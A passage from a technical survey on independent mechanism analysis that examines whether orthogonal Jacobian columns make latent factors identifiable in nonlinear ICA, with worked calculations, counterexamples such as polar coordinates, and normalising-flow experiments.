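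This argument for orthogonality is weaker than it appears, because the total splits in the same way without orthogonality. Applying the same invertible function to both distributions does not change their relative entropy, a fact that Gresele and colleagues state and use elsewhere in the paper. The effect on the recordings therefore equals the effect on the sources, which is always a sum over sources when the sources are independent. Suppose two voices have standard Gaussian distributions, and the intervention doubles the first and triples the second. The terms are 0.318 and 0.654, and they total 0.972 whether the columns are perpendicular or nearly parallel. The column lengths cancel from each term in the formula of Gresele and colleagues, although this is an inference from their equations, not a claim they make. Orthogonality does make the volume factor alone split into one part per source,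 but this split only restates the condition.

### Are independently chosen directions orthogonal?

More substantially, Gresele and colleagues suggest that each column, the direction of one source's influence, can be thought of as drawn independently from an isotropic distribution, which favours no direction over any other. In high dimensions, two such directions are typically close to perpendicular. The trace method for linear systems relies on the same geometry.

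If we choose coordinates so that one of two random directions in n dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the mean squared cosine is 1/n. A typical cosine therefore has size about 1/√n, which is 0.7 in the plane, 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, where the angle is usually within about a degree of 90.

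That argument applies to one pair of columns, but the IMA condition covers all pairs at once. In the standard setting of ICA there are as many sources as observations, so in n dimensions there are n columns and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The squared cosines then add up to (n − 1)/2 on average, which grows with the dimension, and the contrast grows too. The table gives the contrast's exact mean for n independent, uniformly random directions in n dimensions, from a calculation that is not in the papers.

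| Dimensions and sources | Typical cosine of a pair | Mean contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.13 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 50.7 |

The first two values are ln 2 and 2 − ln 2, and for large n the mean is roughly n/2. The heights in Hadamard's inequality explain the growth. The other columns span all but one dimension, so the last column's height is its component in the remaining dimension, which is typically about 1/√n of its length. High dimension is therefore not enough for independently chosen columns to satisfy the condition, even approximately. There must also be many more observations than sources.

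The plane is the worst case because two independent, uniformly random lines in it are equally likely to meet at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees. Half of all pairs are more than 45 degrees away from perpendicular, and only about one pair in 18 is within 5 degrees of it. If the two columns must be exactly orthogonal, the direction of one determines the direction of the other up to sign. For example, if the first voice reaches both microphones equally, along (2, 2), the second has to reach them along (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

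Orthogonality looks like dependence by the standards of the original principle. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a direction in the plane. Two independently chosen directions take 40 bits, but an orthogonal pair takes 21, because the second direction needs only one bit for its sign. Orthogonal columns therefore share about 19 bits of information. The coefficients in the heated room example were dependent in the same way.

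With many observations and few sources, requiring the columns to be orthogonal removes only a small fraction of their free parameters. A direction in 1,000 dimensions has 999 free parameters, and making it perpendicular to one given column removes just one. Independently chosen columns have probability zero of being exactly orthogonal, but they come close. Gresele and colleagues present their condition as an idealisation that approximates this high-dimensional behaviour. However, they define it for equal numbers of sources and observations, where the approximation is poor.

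Simon and colleagues treat orthogonal influence as part of what makes something a distinct factor, so they avoid the step from independence to orthogonality. Under their definition, distinct factors can still be statistically dependent, as hair length and gender are. This resembles Janzing and Garrido Mejia's proposal to build independence into the definition of causal structure. It has the same drawback, because whether the factors people care about satisfy the definition is still a factual question.

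### Many observations and few sources

*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) turned the remark about nature's choices into a theorem. It assumes that the number of observed variables, m, is much larger than the number of sources, d. An image, for example, has thousands of pixels but perhaps only a handful of underlying factors. The possible observations then lie on a d-dimensional surface in the m-dimensional space, an assumption known as the manifold hypothesis.

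The Jacobian now has m rows and d columns, so it has no determinant. Ghosh and colleagues replace the logarithm of the determinant with

$$\tfrac12 \log\left|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}^{\top}\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}\right|,$$

the log volume that the d columns span within the larger space. The entries of $\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}^{\top}\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}$ are the inner products of the columns. The contrast is otherwise the same, and it is again zero only for orthogonal columns.

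For a linear mixing, the theorem assumes that the d columns are independent draws from one isotropic distribution. Then for any tolerance δ > 0,

$$\Pr\left[C_{\mathrm{IMA}} \le \delta\right] \ge 1 - d^2 \exp\left(-\kappa\,(m-1)\,\frac{\delta^2}{d^2}\right),$$

where κ is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The right-hand side can be negative, in which case the bound is empty.)

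The proof first scales every column to length 1, which does not affect the contrast and turns the inner products into cosines. Lévy's lemma states that a smooth function of a random direction in high dimensions is rarely far from its average. The average cosine is zero, so the probability that a given cosine exceeds ε is at most exp(−κ(m − 1)ε²). There are fewer than d² pairs of columns, so the probability that any cosine exceeds ε is at most d² exp(−κ(m − 1)ε²). If none does, the determinant of the matrix of cosines is at least 1 − dε, which keeps the contrast small. Choosing ε = δ/d gives the theorem.

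The bound becomes useful once m is large compared with d² log d/δ². Doubling the number of sources therefore takes slightly more than four times as many observations, and halving the tolerance takes four times as many. Since κ is unspecified, the theorem cannot tell anyone whether 10,000 pixels are enough for 10 factors. A direct calculation, again not from the paper, can. When m is much larger than d, the mean contrast is close to

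$$\frac{d(d-1)}{4m}.$$

For 10 sources, the mean is 5.13 with 10 observations, about 0.23 with 100, and about 0.002 with 10,000. For 100 sources and 10,000 observations, it is about 0.25. So the square of the number of sources has to be small compared with the number of observations.

This answers the objection from the plane, because influences chosen independently and isotropically are nearly orthogonal without anyone having to impose it. But the answer needs both assumptions, and independence is the weaker of the two. Suppose a cocktail party has very many microphones, and each voice reaches each microphone with a positive weight, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One speaker's weights contain no information about another's. Yet the average product of two weights is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine between two speakers' columns of weights approaches 3/4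 as the number of microphones grows. The angle settles near 41 degrees and the contrast near 0.41, so adding microphones does not make the columns orthogonal. They all point into the same corner of the space because no weight is negative. (This calculation is new, but the standard illustration of the cocktail party also uses positive weights.) Lévy's lemma requires directions whose inner product is as likely to be negative as positive, and independence alone does not guarantee that.

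The theorem also covers nonlinear mixing, though only of a special kind. Ghosh and colleagues divide the range of each source into short intervals and draw a new random direction for every interval. As a source increases, it moves the observations along a path of straight segments, whose corners they then smooth. The mixing function adds up these paths:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{f}_1(s_1) + \mathbf{f}_2(s_2) + \dots + \mathbf{f}_d(s_d).$$

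The same probability bound holds for these functions. Because **f** is a sum, the influence of a source depends only on its own value. This excludes polar coordinates, where the effect of the angle depends on the distance, and images in which brighter light makes an object's movements change the pixels more. Ghosh and colleagues do not present their construction as the only way to generate such functions, but the theorem does not cover nonlinear mixing with interactions. Whether the factors behind real data resemble such draws is an empirical question.

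### The choice of units

Orthogonality also depends on the scale on which each observation is measured. In the previous section's example, the observations are the sum and the difference of two sources, so the mixing has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), with inner product 1 − 1 = 0. If the first sensor's readings are doubled, the columns become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and both have length √5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the contrast is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223. The sources and their physical effects are the same, but the mixing no longer satisfies the orthogonality condition.

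The contrast stays the same if one rescales the sources or rotates the observations, but not necessarily if one rescales the observations individually. A new example with polar coordinates shows how far such rescaling can move the Jacobian's columns from orthogonality. If someone records x in metres and y in centimetres, the two columns have a cosine of 0.9998 at 45 degrees, so they are almost parallel.

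This is awkward for a condition meant to express independence. A microphone's gain has nothing to do with where the guests stand, so changing the gain should not affect whether their positions count as tuned to each other. Sometimes there is also no natural choice of units. If one sensor measures temperature and another pressure, the inner product adds squared degrees to squared pascals, and their relative weight depends on a convention. This is less of a problem for pixels, which all measure brightness, but an image file may store brightness on a nonlinear scale, and changing that scale changes the columns.

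Linear mixing shows the dependence in the opposite direction. Whitening, a routine preprocessing step, reduces a linear mixing to a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the contrast of the two microphones drops from 0.805 to 0. The true linear mixing therefore satisfies the condition whenever the data are whitened first, and this is not evidence about the speakers. If the mixing is nonlinear, a single linear step cannot in general bring the contrast to 0 at every point.

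A curved sensor scale acts like a change of units that varies with the signal, which helps explain an experiment by Sliwa and colleagues. They built random mixing functions for five sources from neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. Each layer rotated its input (possibly with a reflection) and then applied the same nonlinear curve to every coordinate. A rotation alone has orthogonal columns, but the curve multiplies each row of the Jacobian by its slope at that coordinate's current value, and unequal slopes have the same effect as turning up one sensor. The networks' average contrast, and so their departure from orthogonality, grew steadily with the number of layers, even though each layer was simple and nobody fitted the layers to one another.

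In high dimensions the objection has less force, provided that the influences really are random. Take 1,000 sensors and isotropic columns, and double the readings of half the sensors. The distribution of the columns is no longer isotropic, but the typical cosine rises only to what one would expect with about 735 sensors. The change matters only if a few sensors dominate the rest, because the others then contribute almost nothing to the inner product. (This estimate, too, is new.)

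The alternative is a condition that does not depend on units. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Independence* that there is no universal notion of independence between mechanisms comparable to statistical independence, and they treat orthogonality as one possible criterion in a larger family. Their strictest criterion requires the product of two columns to be zero sensor by sensor, so that no sensor responds to more than one factor. The columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) fail it because their products, 1 and −1, cancel only when summed. Rescaling a sensor cannot make a zero product nonzero or a nonzero product zero, so whether the criterion holds does not depend on the units. It is also the only way for two columns to stay orthogonal in all units, because the sum of the products remains zero under every weighting of the sensors only if each product is zero. At the cocktail party,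 each microphone would then pick up at most one speaker, so the voices would not need unmixing.

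## Does orthogonality make the latent factors recoverable?

Orthogonality helps to recover latent factors only if it excludes the spurious solutions of nonlinear ICA. For conformal mixing functions, which stretch all the factors by the same amount at each point, orthogonality, independence and some mild conditions are enough to identify the factors. They are not enough for orthogonal coordinate transformations in general, and polar coordinates are a counterexample. A 2026 proof covers the general case, but it relies heavily on further assumptions.

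### The two standard recipes

Gresele and colleagues begin with the two known ways to construct spurious solutions. For one of them, the Darmois construction, they prove that every solution has a positive IMA contrast if at least two of the observations are statistically dependent.

The reason is that the Jacobian is triangular. The last Darmois factor affects only the last observation, so the only nonzero entry in its column is at the bottom. Any column orthogonal to it must have a zero at the bottom. Repeating the argument for the next-to-last column, and so on, leaves only the diagonal entries. Each observation would then depend only on its own factor, and since the Darmois factors are independent, the observations would be too.

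In the earlier example with the sum and the difference of two uniform sources, the true mixing has contrast 0. The Darmois solution has the local contrast

$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(1+(2y_2-1)^2\bigr),$$

which is 0 when the second Darmois factor $y_2$ is ½ and approaches 0.347 near 0 and 1. Its average is 0.132. (This is a new calculation.) If the observations were already independent, the construction would merely replace each one by its rank, and the contrast would be 0.

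For the rotated-Gaussian map, Gresele and colleagues need the true mixing function to be conformal. A conformal function leaves angles alone, so the contrast of the scrambled model equals that of the map itself. With two factors and a rotation by θ, the columns of the map's Jacobian point along

$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_2\sin\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad (-a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos\theta),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the slopes of the functions that convert Gaussian values back to the factors' own scales. The inner product is $(a_2^2-a_1^2)\sin\theta\cos\theta$. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, this vanishes everywhere only if the slopes are always equal. But $a_1$ depends only on the first new factor and $a_2$ only on the second, so they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. A constant slope means that the factor was Gaussian to begin with.

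For two uniform factors and a rotation by 45 degrees, the Jacobian columns at the point (0.9, 0.9) are only 22 degrees from parallel. With more factors, the theorem requires that at least one factor be non-Gaussian and that the rotation not map that factor's axis onto another factor's axis.

Both theorems compare the true model with one family of rivals, whereas identifiability requires excluding all of them.

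### Mixing functions that preserve lengths or angles

Suppose two mixing functions **f** and **g** fit the same observations. The function $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{g}^{-1}\circ\mathbf{f}$ then converts the first model's factors into the second's. If **f** and **g** both preserve lengths, or both preserve angles, so does **h**. Since **h** maps between flat spaces of the same dimension, this restricts it to a small class of functions.

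The most restrictive class consists of local isometries, which preserve small lengths. Their Jacobian columns are orthogonal and all have length 1. Rolling up a sheet of paper is a local isometry, because it bends the sheet without stretching it. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proves that local isometry and non-Gaussian factors are sufficient for recovery. A classical theorem shows that if the Jacobian of **h** is a rotation or reflection at every point, it must be the same one at every point. The problem is then linear, and independence determines the rotation as in linear ICA.

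Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, extend this to conformal maps, where the common length of the columns can vary from point to point. For three or more factors, a theorem by Liouville says that **h** must have the form

$$\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{b} + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{a})}{\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{a}\|^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \varepsilon \in \{0,2\},$$

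where **A** is a rotation or reflection, α is a number, and **a** and **b** are fixed points. If ε is 0, this is again a linear problem. If ε is 2, the function also contains an inversion, which exchanges the inside and the outside of a sphere.

When independent factors each range over an interval, together they fill a box, and an inversion would make them dependent by curving at least one of the box's faces. An inversion turns a flat face into a piece of a sphere unless the face's plane passes through the centre **a**, and the planes of two parallel faces cannot both pass through **a**. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues also covers unbounded factors. It assumes that at most one factor is Gaussian and that each factor's density is positive and twice continuously differentiable on some interval. Under these assumptions, it identifies the factors up to order, sign, shifts and one common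 scale.

With two factors, conformal maps are far more varied. For example, by the Riemann mapping theorem, some conformal map turns the interior of a square into the interior of a disc. Buchholz and colleagues still prove identifiability if each factor ranges over a bounded interval and its density there stays between two positive constants.

These theorems compare conformal models only with each other, so they do not rule out an alternative model that satisfies the orthogonality condition but stretches its factors unequally.

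### Polar coordinates and Gaussian data

Such unequal stretching occurs in polar coordinates. Suppose the radius r and the angle θ are drawn independently. The angle is uniform between 0 and 2π, and the radius has the Rayleigh distribution, with density $r e^{-r^2/2}$. To get the density of the observed position (x, y), divide the density of the sources by the Jacobian determinant, which is r:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{r e^{-r^2/2}}{2\pi}\cdot\frac1r = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

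The observations are therefore two independent standard Gaussian variables. A second model can treat x and y as the sources and use the identity as the mixing function. Both models have independent sources, orthogonal columns and the same distribution of observations. But the radius and the angle each depend on both x and y, so the two models disagree about the factors.

Linear ICA works when at most one source is Gaussian, but that condition does not help here. The polar model has no Gaussian source, and neither does the other model if its sources are the ranks of x and y. Its mixing function then converts each rank to a Gaussian value, so its Jacobian is diagonal and the columns stay orthogonal. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that one has to exclude Gaussian observations, not just Gaussian sources. Gresele and colleagues mention the example in a footnote as a case where identifiability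 fails and their condition of dependent observations matters.

The problem extends beyond Gaussian data. Buchholz and colleagues prove that for any smooth distribution that is unchanged by rotation, some orthogonal mixing function produces it from independent uniform factors. In three dimensions, for example, a point's distance from the centre, latitude and longitude are independent under such a distribution, and changing each one moves the point in a direction orthogonal to the others. Tilting the axis gives new latitudes and longitudes that fit the data equally well, although each is generally a mixture of the old ones.

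Buchholz and colleagues don't regard this as a general obstacle, for two reasons. First, the observations are rotation-invariant only if the distribution of the factors exactly matches the mixing function. Second, polar coordinates are not invertible at the edges of their range, since all angles give the same point at radius 0, and the angles 0 and 2π coincide at every radius. A theorem could therefore exclude the example by requiring the mixing function to remain invertible at the edges.

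### What local identifiability means

For orthogonal coordinate transformations in general, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property, which they call local identifiability. Let the factors be uniform on the open unit cube, which costs no generality because rescaling factors does not affect orthogonality. Consider two families of mixing functions in the class, $\mathbf{f}_t$ and $\boldsymbol{\Phi}_t$, that change smoothly over time t. (They must be analytic in t, meaning that a power series describes the change around each time.) The class is locally identifiable if the two families must be equal at all times whenever

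1. they agree at time 0,
2. they produce the same distribution of observations at every time, and
3. for some ε > 0, they agree at every time on all factor values within ε of the cube's boundary.

Someone who knows the mixing at the start, and near the boundary at all times, can track how it changes everywhere else from unlabelled observations. The change can be large, even though the result is called "local". But the result leaves open whether there are spurious solutions that no gradual change would reach.

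The proof turns the conditions into partial differential equations. With two uniform factors and the identity as the true mixing, these are familiar equations. Suppose a rival starts to move each point with velocity $(v_1, v_2)$. Keeping the observations uniform and the columns orthogonal requires, respectively,

$$\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial s_1} + \frac{\partial v_2}{\partial s_2} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial v_1}{\partial s_2} + \frac{\partial v_2}{\partial s_1} = 0.$$

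Differentiating the left equation by $s_1$ and the right one by $s_2$, and then subtracting, gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial s_1^2} = \frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial s_2^2}.$$

This is the equation of a vibrating string, with $s_2$ as time. Since the rival leaves points near the boundary fixed, the string starts flat and at rest, and stays that way. So $v_1$ is zero everywhere, and the same argument applies to $v_2$.

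Without the boundary condition, the string can vibrate. If the rival only has to map the square onto itself, the velocities

$$v_1 = \sin(\pi s_1)\cos(\pi s_2), \qquad v_2 = -\cos(\pi s_1)\sin(\pi s_2)$$

solve both equations and push no point through a side. For a small enough movement, this standing wave mixes the factors while barely disturbing uniformity or orthogonality. In a rectangle, such waves exist only if the ratio of the sides is a ratio of whole numbers, which is almost never true of sides drawn at random.

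This agrees with another theorem by Buchholz and colleagues. If the mixing stretches each uniform factor by a randomly drawn amount and then rotates them, with probability 1 it cannot be gradually changed into a rival, even without the boundary condition. They expect this to hold for all amounts of stretching, including equal ones, but could not prove it. The standing wave solves the equations only to first order, so it is not a counterexample.

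Volume-preserving functions, whose Jacobian determinant is always 1, are not even locally identifiable. One counterexample is to rotate the points of a ball inside the cube around its centre, by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre and falls to zero at the ball's surface. This preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and it moves nothing near the cube's boundary, but it mixes the factors. Buchholz and colleagues construct similar counterexamples for non-uniform factors.

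| Class of mixing functions | Requirement on the Jacobian | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | Orthogonal columns of length 1 | Yes, if they are not Gaussian |
| Conformal maps | Orthogonal columns of equal length | Yes, under mild conditions |
| Orthogonal coordinate transformations | Orthogonal columns of any length | Locally, but not for rotation-invariant data |
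| Volume-preserving functions | Determinant 1 | No, not even locally |

With ten factors and ten observed variables, volume preservation imposes one equation on the Jacobian at each point, orthogonality imposes 45, and conformality imposes 54. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that orthogonality is enough to recover the factors for "typical" combinations of mixing function and source distribution, but they do not state the conjecture precisely. In 2025, Nguyen and Fu wrote that the approach still lacked a comprehensive account of identifiability.

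### A proof for general orthogonal Jacobians

Simon and colleagues offer such an account. They allow the columns to have any lengths and the factors to be dependent. Their theorems place four requirements on the mixing function:

- It is invertible and real-analytic, so around each point it equals its Taylor series. Its behaviour near a single point then determines it everywhere.
- It is regular at the boundary. If one replaces each factor by its rank, so that the factors range over a cube, the function must extend analytically to the closed cube, and its columns must stay linearly independent on the faces. (Before taking ranks, one may apply certain rotations that leave the factors' distribution and the column lengths unchanged.)
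- Its columns are orthogonal at every point.
- It obeys a rule against purely joint variation, which concerns pairs of models.

The rule applies to any two models in the class that describe the same observations. At each observation, each model has a set of perpendicular directions in which its factors act. Let **R** be the orthogonal matrix that relates the two sets. Under the rule, if all derivatives of **R** with respect to a single factor, of every order and for every factor, are zero at some point, then all mixed derivatives must also be zero there. Any difference in how the two models' directions turn must therefore be visible when factors change one at a time.

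One of the two theorems assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. The other does not assume independence but requires that the factors have bounded ranges and that all combinations of their values can occur. In both cases, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

The proof starts at the boundary and works inwards. After rescaling, the factors of both models fill a cube, and the function that converts one set into the other maps the cube onto itself. Regularity ensures that this function maps faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. On a face, the direction that leads off the face in one model must match the corresponding direction in the other. An edge lies on one face from every pair of opposite faces except one, so all the directions match there. Along an edge, **R** can therefore only reorder directions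 and flip their signs, and it is the same at every point.

At a corner of the cube, one edge runs along each factor, so all the single-factor derivatives of **R** are zero. The rule against joint variation makes the mixed derivatives zero there as well. Since **R** is analytic, it is constant throughout the cube, so each factor in one model depends on only one factor in the other. If the factors are independent and have unlimited range, a fixed rotation may remain, but allowing at most one Gaussian factor rules it out.

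### How the boundary condition excludes polar coordinates

Simon and colleagues' limit of one Gaussian factor does not exclude the polar example, for the reason already given. The rule against joint variation does not exclude it either. The matrix relating the polar to the Cartesian directions turns steadily with the angle, so its derivative with respect to the angle alone is never zero, and the rule does not apply.

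Regularity at the boundary does exclude it. With ranks u and v for the radius and the angle, the polar model becomes

$$r = \sqrt{-2\log(1-u)}, \qquad \theta = 2\pi v.$$

The side u = 0 of the square collapses to one point, the observations go to infinity as u approaches 1, and the sides v = 0 and v = 1 map to the same half-line. The Cartesian model also fails the condition, because the highest and lowest ranks correspond to infinite values of x and y.

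This condition excludes much more than polar coordinates. A function that extends continuously to a closed cube is bounded, so the observations must be bounded. The factors may be unbounded only if the mixing function compresses their extremes. A linear mixing of two voices with unbounded amplitudes does not, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Comon's linear theorem does, provided at most one of the voices is Gaussian. Simon and colleagues present their result as a nonlinear generalisation of linear ICA, but it does not include Comon's theorem as a special case.

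Polar coordinates can satisfy the condition if their range is smaller. Suppose the radius runs from 1 to 2 and the angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so the observations fill a quarter of a ring. The mapping is regular on all four sides, and the Cartesian coordinates are no longer an alternative, because they don't fill a rectangle. Each edge of the data is a curve along which one polar coordinate is constant, so the boundary provides information about the factors that the orthogonality condition does not.

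### How much the rule against joint variation adds

Away from the boundary, orthogonality leaves considerable freedom. A new example with two factors shows this. Let the observations (x, y) fill the unit square with any positive density. In one model, the factors are x and y. For another model, define

$$b = y + 0.1\,\sin(\pi y)\cos(\pi x).$$

The curves of constant b run from the left side of the square to the right side and meet both at right angles. The bottom side is the curve b = 0 and the top side is b = 1. The curves between them bend; for instance, b = 0.5 climbs from a height of about 0.40 on the left to 0.60 on the right. From each point on the bottom side, exactly one path crosses all these curves at right angles and reaches the top. Let a be the position where the path starts.

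Each point of the square corresponds to a unique pair (a, b), and every pair with both values between 0 and 1 occurs. Changing a moves the point along a curve of constant b, and changing b moves it at right angles to that curve, so the columns of the mapping's Jacobian are orthogonal. The mapping is analytic and regular up to the boundary. Although b is a mixture of x and y, the mapping satisfies every condition of the theorem for dependent factors except the rule against joint variation.

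The two models' directions agree on all four sides but differ by about 17 degrees at the centre. At a corner, all single-factor derivatives of **R** are therefore zero even though **R** is not constant, which violates the rule. Without the rule, the theorem for dependent factors would be false. Applying the same construction to any two factors of a higher-dimensional box gives a rival for every conformal mixing function.

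It is less clear whether the theorem needs the rule when the factors are independent, because a rival's factors must then be independent too. The standing wave in the previous argument also has directions that agree on the sides of the square and differ inside, and the rule excludes it too. But it meets the remaining conditions only to first order, so it is not a full counterexample. The theorem for independent factors might hold without the rule, but the published proof depends on it.

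Simon and colleagues justify the rule by the ICM principle. They argue that if varying two factors together revealed structure that varying each separately did not, that structure would be a mechanism belonging to neither factor. This claim is much more specific than the principle, which places no condition on derivatives at points where the single-factor derivatives vanish. The rule also assumes part of what the theorem is meant to establish, because identifiability is a claim about pairs of models and the rule bans certain pairs without determining which model in each pair is wrong.

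They reply that the rule is ultimately a condition on each model by itself. In the example with the square, that reading would favour x and y, whose directions never turn. But if a conformal map then bends the square, both models' directions turn as the factors change one at a time, while the matrix **R** between them stays the same. Looking at each model separately may then no longer rule out either.

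### Dependent factors and the shape of their range

Matthes and colleagues observe that without assumptions about the distribution of the factors, even local isometries are identifiable only up to affine maps, which include rotations. This seems to contradict the theorem for dependent factors. The Jacobian of a local isometry has orthogonal columns of equal length, and if that leaves the axes undetermined, it is unclear how the weaker condition of orthogonal columns of arbitrary length could determine them.

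The results are compatible because Simon and colleagues make an assumption about the distribution. Every combination of factor values must be possible, though some can occur more often than others, so the factors fill a box. Rotating a box generally takes it out of line with the axes, which leaves only rotations that reorder or flip the axes. For local isometries, this assumption is enough to recover the factors up to reordering and flips, without the rule against joint variation. For general orthogonal functions, alternatives such as the curved grid also fill a box, so the rule is needed to exclude them.

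For conformal maps, the factors' joint range can also have other shapes. Simon and colleagues prove that if there are three or more factors and their joint range is bounded and known in advance, the factors are identifiable up to the rotations and reflections that preserve that range, unless an inversion also preserves it. A ball does not meet this condition, because some inversions map it onto itself and distort its interior. The factors need not be independent.

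Whether all combinations occur depends on the data set. Simon and colleagues give the example of two binary factors, where the first causes the second. If the second always copies the first, two of the four combinations never occur and the condition fails. If it copies the first with probability 0.9, all four occur, and the condition holds despite the strong dependence. Altitude and temperature could satisfy the condition in principle, since someone can heat a room on a mountain, but a table of outdoor temperatures would not contain such cases.

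Simon and colleagues also say that their result challenges the impossibility claims about unsupervised disentanglement (learning separate factors without labels), but it doesn't conflict with the best-known of these theorems. That theorem, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), applies to arbitrary generative models and shows that the task is impossible without assumptions about models and data. Their result assumes orthogonality, regular boundaries and a full box of factor values.

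### Smoothness, approximation and existence

Requiring the mixing function to be analytic can make the factors identifiable even without orthogonality. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) assume that all the factors are independent and share a known density with a kink, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. If the mixing function and its inverse are analytic, the factors are then identifiable up to order, sign and shifts.

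When two such models fit the same data, their log densities differ by the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant. That logarithm is analytic, so it has no kinks, and every kink in one model's density must cancel a kink in the other's. The kinks can cancel only if the surfaces on which they lie coincide, and those surfaces distinguish the factors. The rotated-Gaussian map does not apply here, because converting a kinked density to a Gaussian one requires a function that is not analytic.

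Manring and Huang caution that, on a closed, bounded region, analytic functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the functions that generate spurious solutions. They therefore consider identifiability to be only theoretical for some bounded factors, such as those with a triangular density. This caution also matters for Simon and colleagues, who use analyticity to extend information from a corner of the closed cube to its interior, because no finite sample can show that a mixing function is analytic and not merely smooth.

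All these theorems also assume that their conditions hold exactly. If a function's Jacobian is close to a rotation at every point, known bounds limit how far the function can be from a single rotation. Buchholz and colleagues point out that a finite-sample analysis would need such bounds, and that even the exact version is missing for orthogonal coordinate transformations. A small contrast therefore does not guarantee that the recovered factors are close to the true ones.

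Identifiability also does not guarantee that an orthogonal model exists that fits a given data set. The Darmois construction always produces independent factors, but *From Core to Detail* (2026) conjectures that models with both independent factors and orthogonal columns cannot approximate every distribution. This is plausible because the equations outnumber the unknown functions when there are many factors. Orthogonality imposes only one equation on two functions when there are two factors, which is why curved grids are easy to construct, but 45 equations on ten functions when there are ten. *From Core to Detail* therefore recommends orthogonality only as a soft constraint, which a model may violate somewhat to fit the data better.

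## What happens when models are trained with orthogonal influences?

The identifiability theorems apply to models that fit the data exactly and have orthogonal Jacobian columns everywhere. Trained neural networks only approximate this, so researchers have tested whether training with the orthogonality condition recovers the true factors in data where they are known. Some added the IMA contrast to the training objective as a penalty. Others found that variational autoencoders, a common type of generative model, already contain almost the same penalty without being designed to.

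### Normalising flows with a penalty

A normalising flow is a neural network made of invertible layers. It learns an unmixing function **g** that turns observations into proposed factors, and the inverse of **g** is the proposed mixing function. Because the network is invertible, one can compute exactly how probable it makes each observation:

$$\log p_{\mathbf{g}}(\mathbf{x}) = \log p_{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})) + \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{g}}(\mathbf{x})|.$$

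The first term is the log density of the proposed factors under a fixed distribution with independent components. The second corrects for the change in volume. Ordinary training maximises the average of this log-likelihood over the data, which favours solutions that fit well and have independent factors, including spurious ones.

Gresele and colleagues therefore subtract the contrast, with a weight λ:

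$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{g}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\mathbf{g}}(\mathbf{x})\bigr] - \lambda\, C_{\mathrm{IMA}}(\mathbf{g}^{-1}, p_{\mathbf{y}}).$$

If the true mixing satisfies the orthogonality condition, the true model has zero penalty and still reaches the maximum. If the true mixing has a contrast of 0.2 and λ is 1, the penalty lowers the true model's score by 0.2. A wrong model with orthogonal columns then scores higher if its average log-likelihood is less than 0.2 below the true model's. The penalty can therefore favour a wrong model when the assumption is false, and a larger λ makes this more likely.

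The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because each training step needs the full matrix of derivatives. This computation grows with the cube of the number of sources. Training one of these flows took about six hours with seven sources.

### How to score a recovered factor

All these experiments need a score that ignores the order and scale of the factors, usually the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, one computes the rank correlation between every true factor and every recovered one, pairs the factors to maximize the total correlation, and averages the correlations of the pairs, ignoring their signs. A perfect recovery scores 1.

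However, a useless recovery can have an MCC well above 0. At 45 degrees, the rotated-Gaussian map mixes two independent factors as thoroughly as it can, but each mixed factor still has a rank correlation of 0.69 with each true one, so the MCC is 0.69. (This is a new calculation.) With two factors, no angle gives a lower score.

Gresele and colleagues also introduced a nonlinear version of the Amari distance, an older measure from linear ICA. It is computed from the product of the Jacobians of the learned unmixing and the true mixing. If every recovered factor depends on exactly one true factor, this product has a single nonzero entry in each row and column, and the distance is 0. With two factors, the distance is 4 if all four entries have the same absolute value.

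### Mixing functions that satisfy the condition

In the main experiment, Gresele and colleagues drew sources uniformly from a cube and mixed them with random Möbius transformations, which are conformal, so the true contrast was exactly 0. They trained 50 flows for each combination of dimension (5 or 7) and λ (0, 0.5 or 1). Most models fitted the data well at every λ, but those trained with a penalty (λ > 0) recovered the sources better by both measures. In the main comparison, λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 differed little. The paper plots the distributions of the results without giving average scores.

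They also ran FastICA, a standard method for linear ICA, on the same kind of data. The penalised flows had the best median scores, followed by FastICA and then the unpenalised flows, even though FastICA is linear and could not represent the true mixing. When the true mixing was linear, the penalised flows recovered the sources almost perfectly, and the unpenalised ones still failed.

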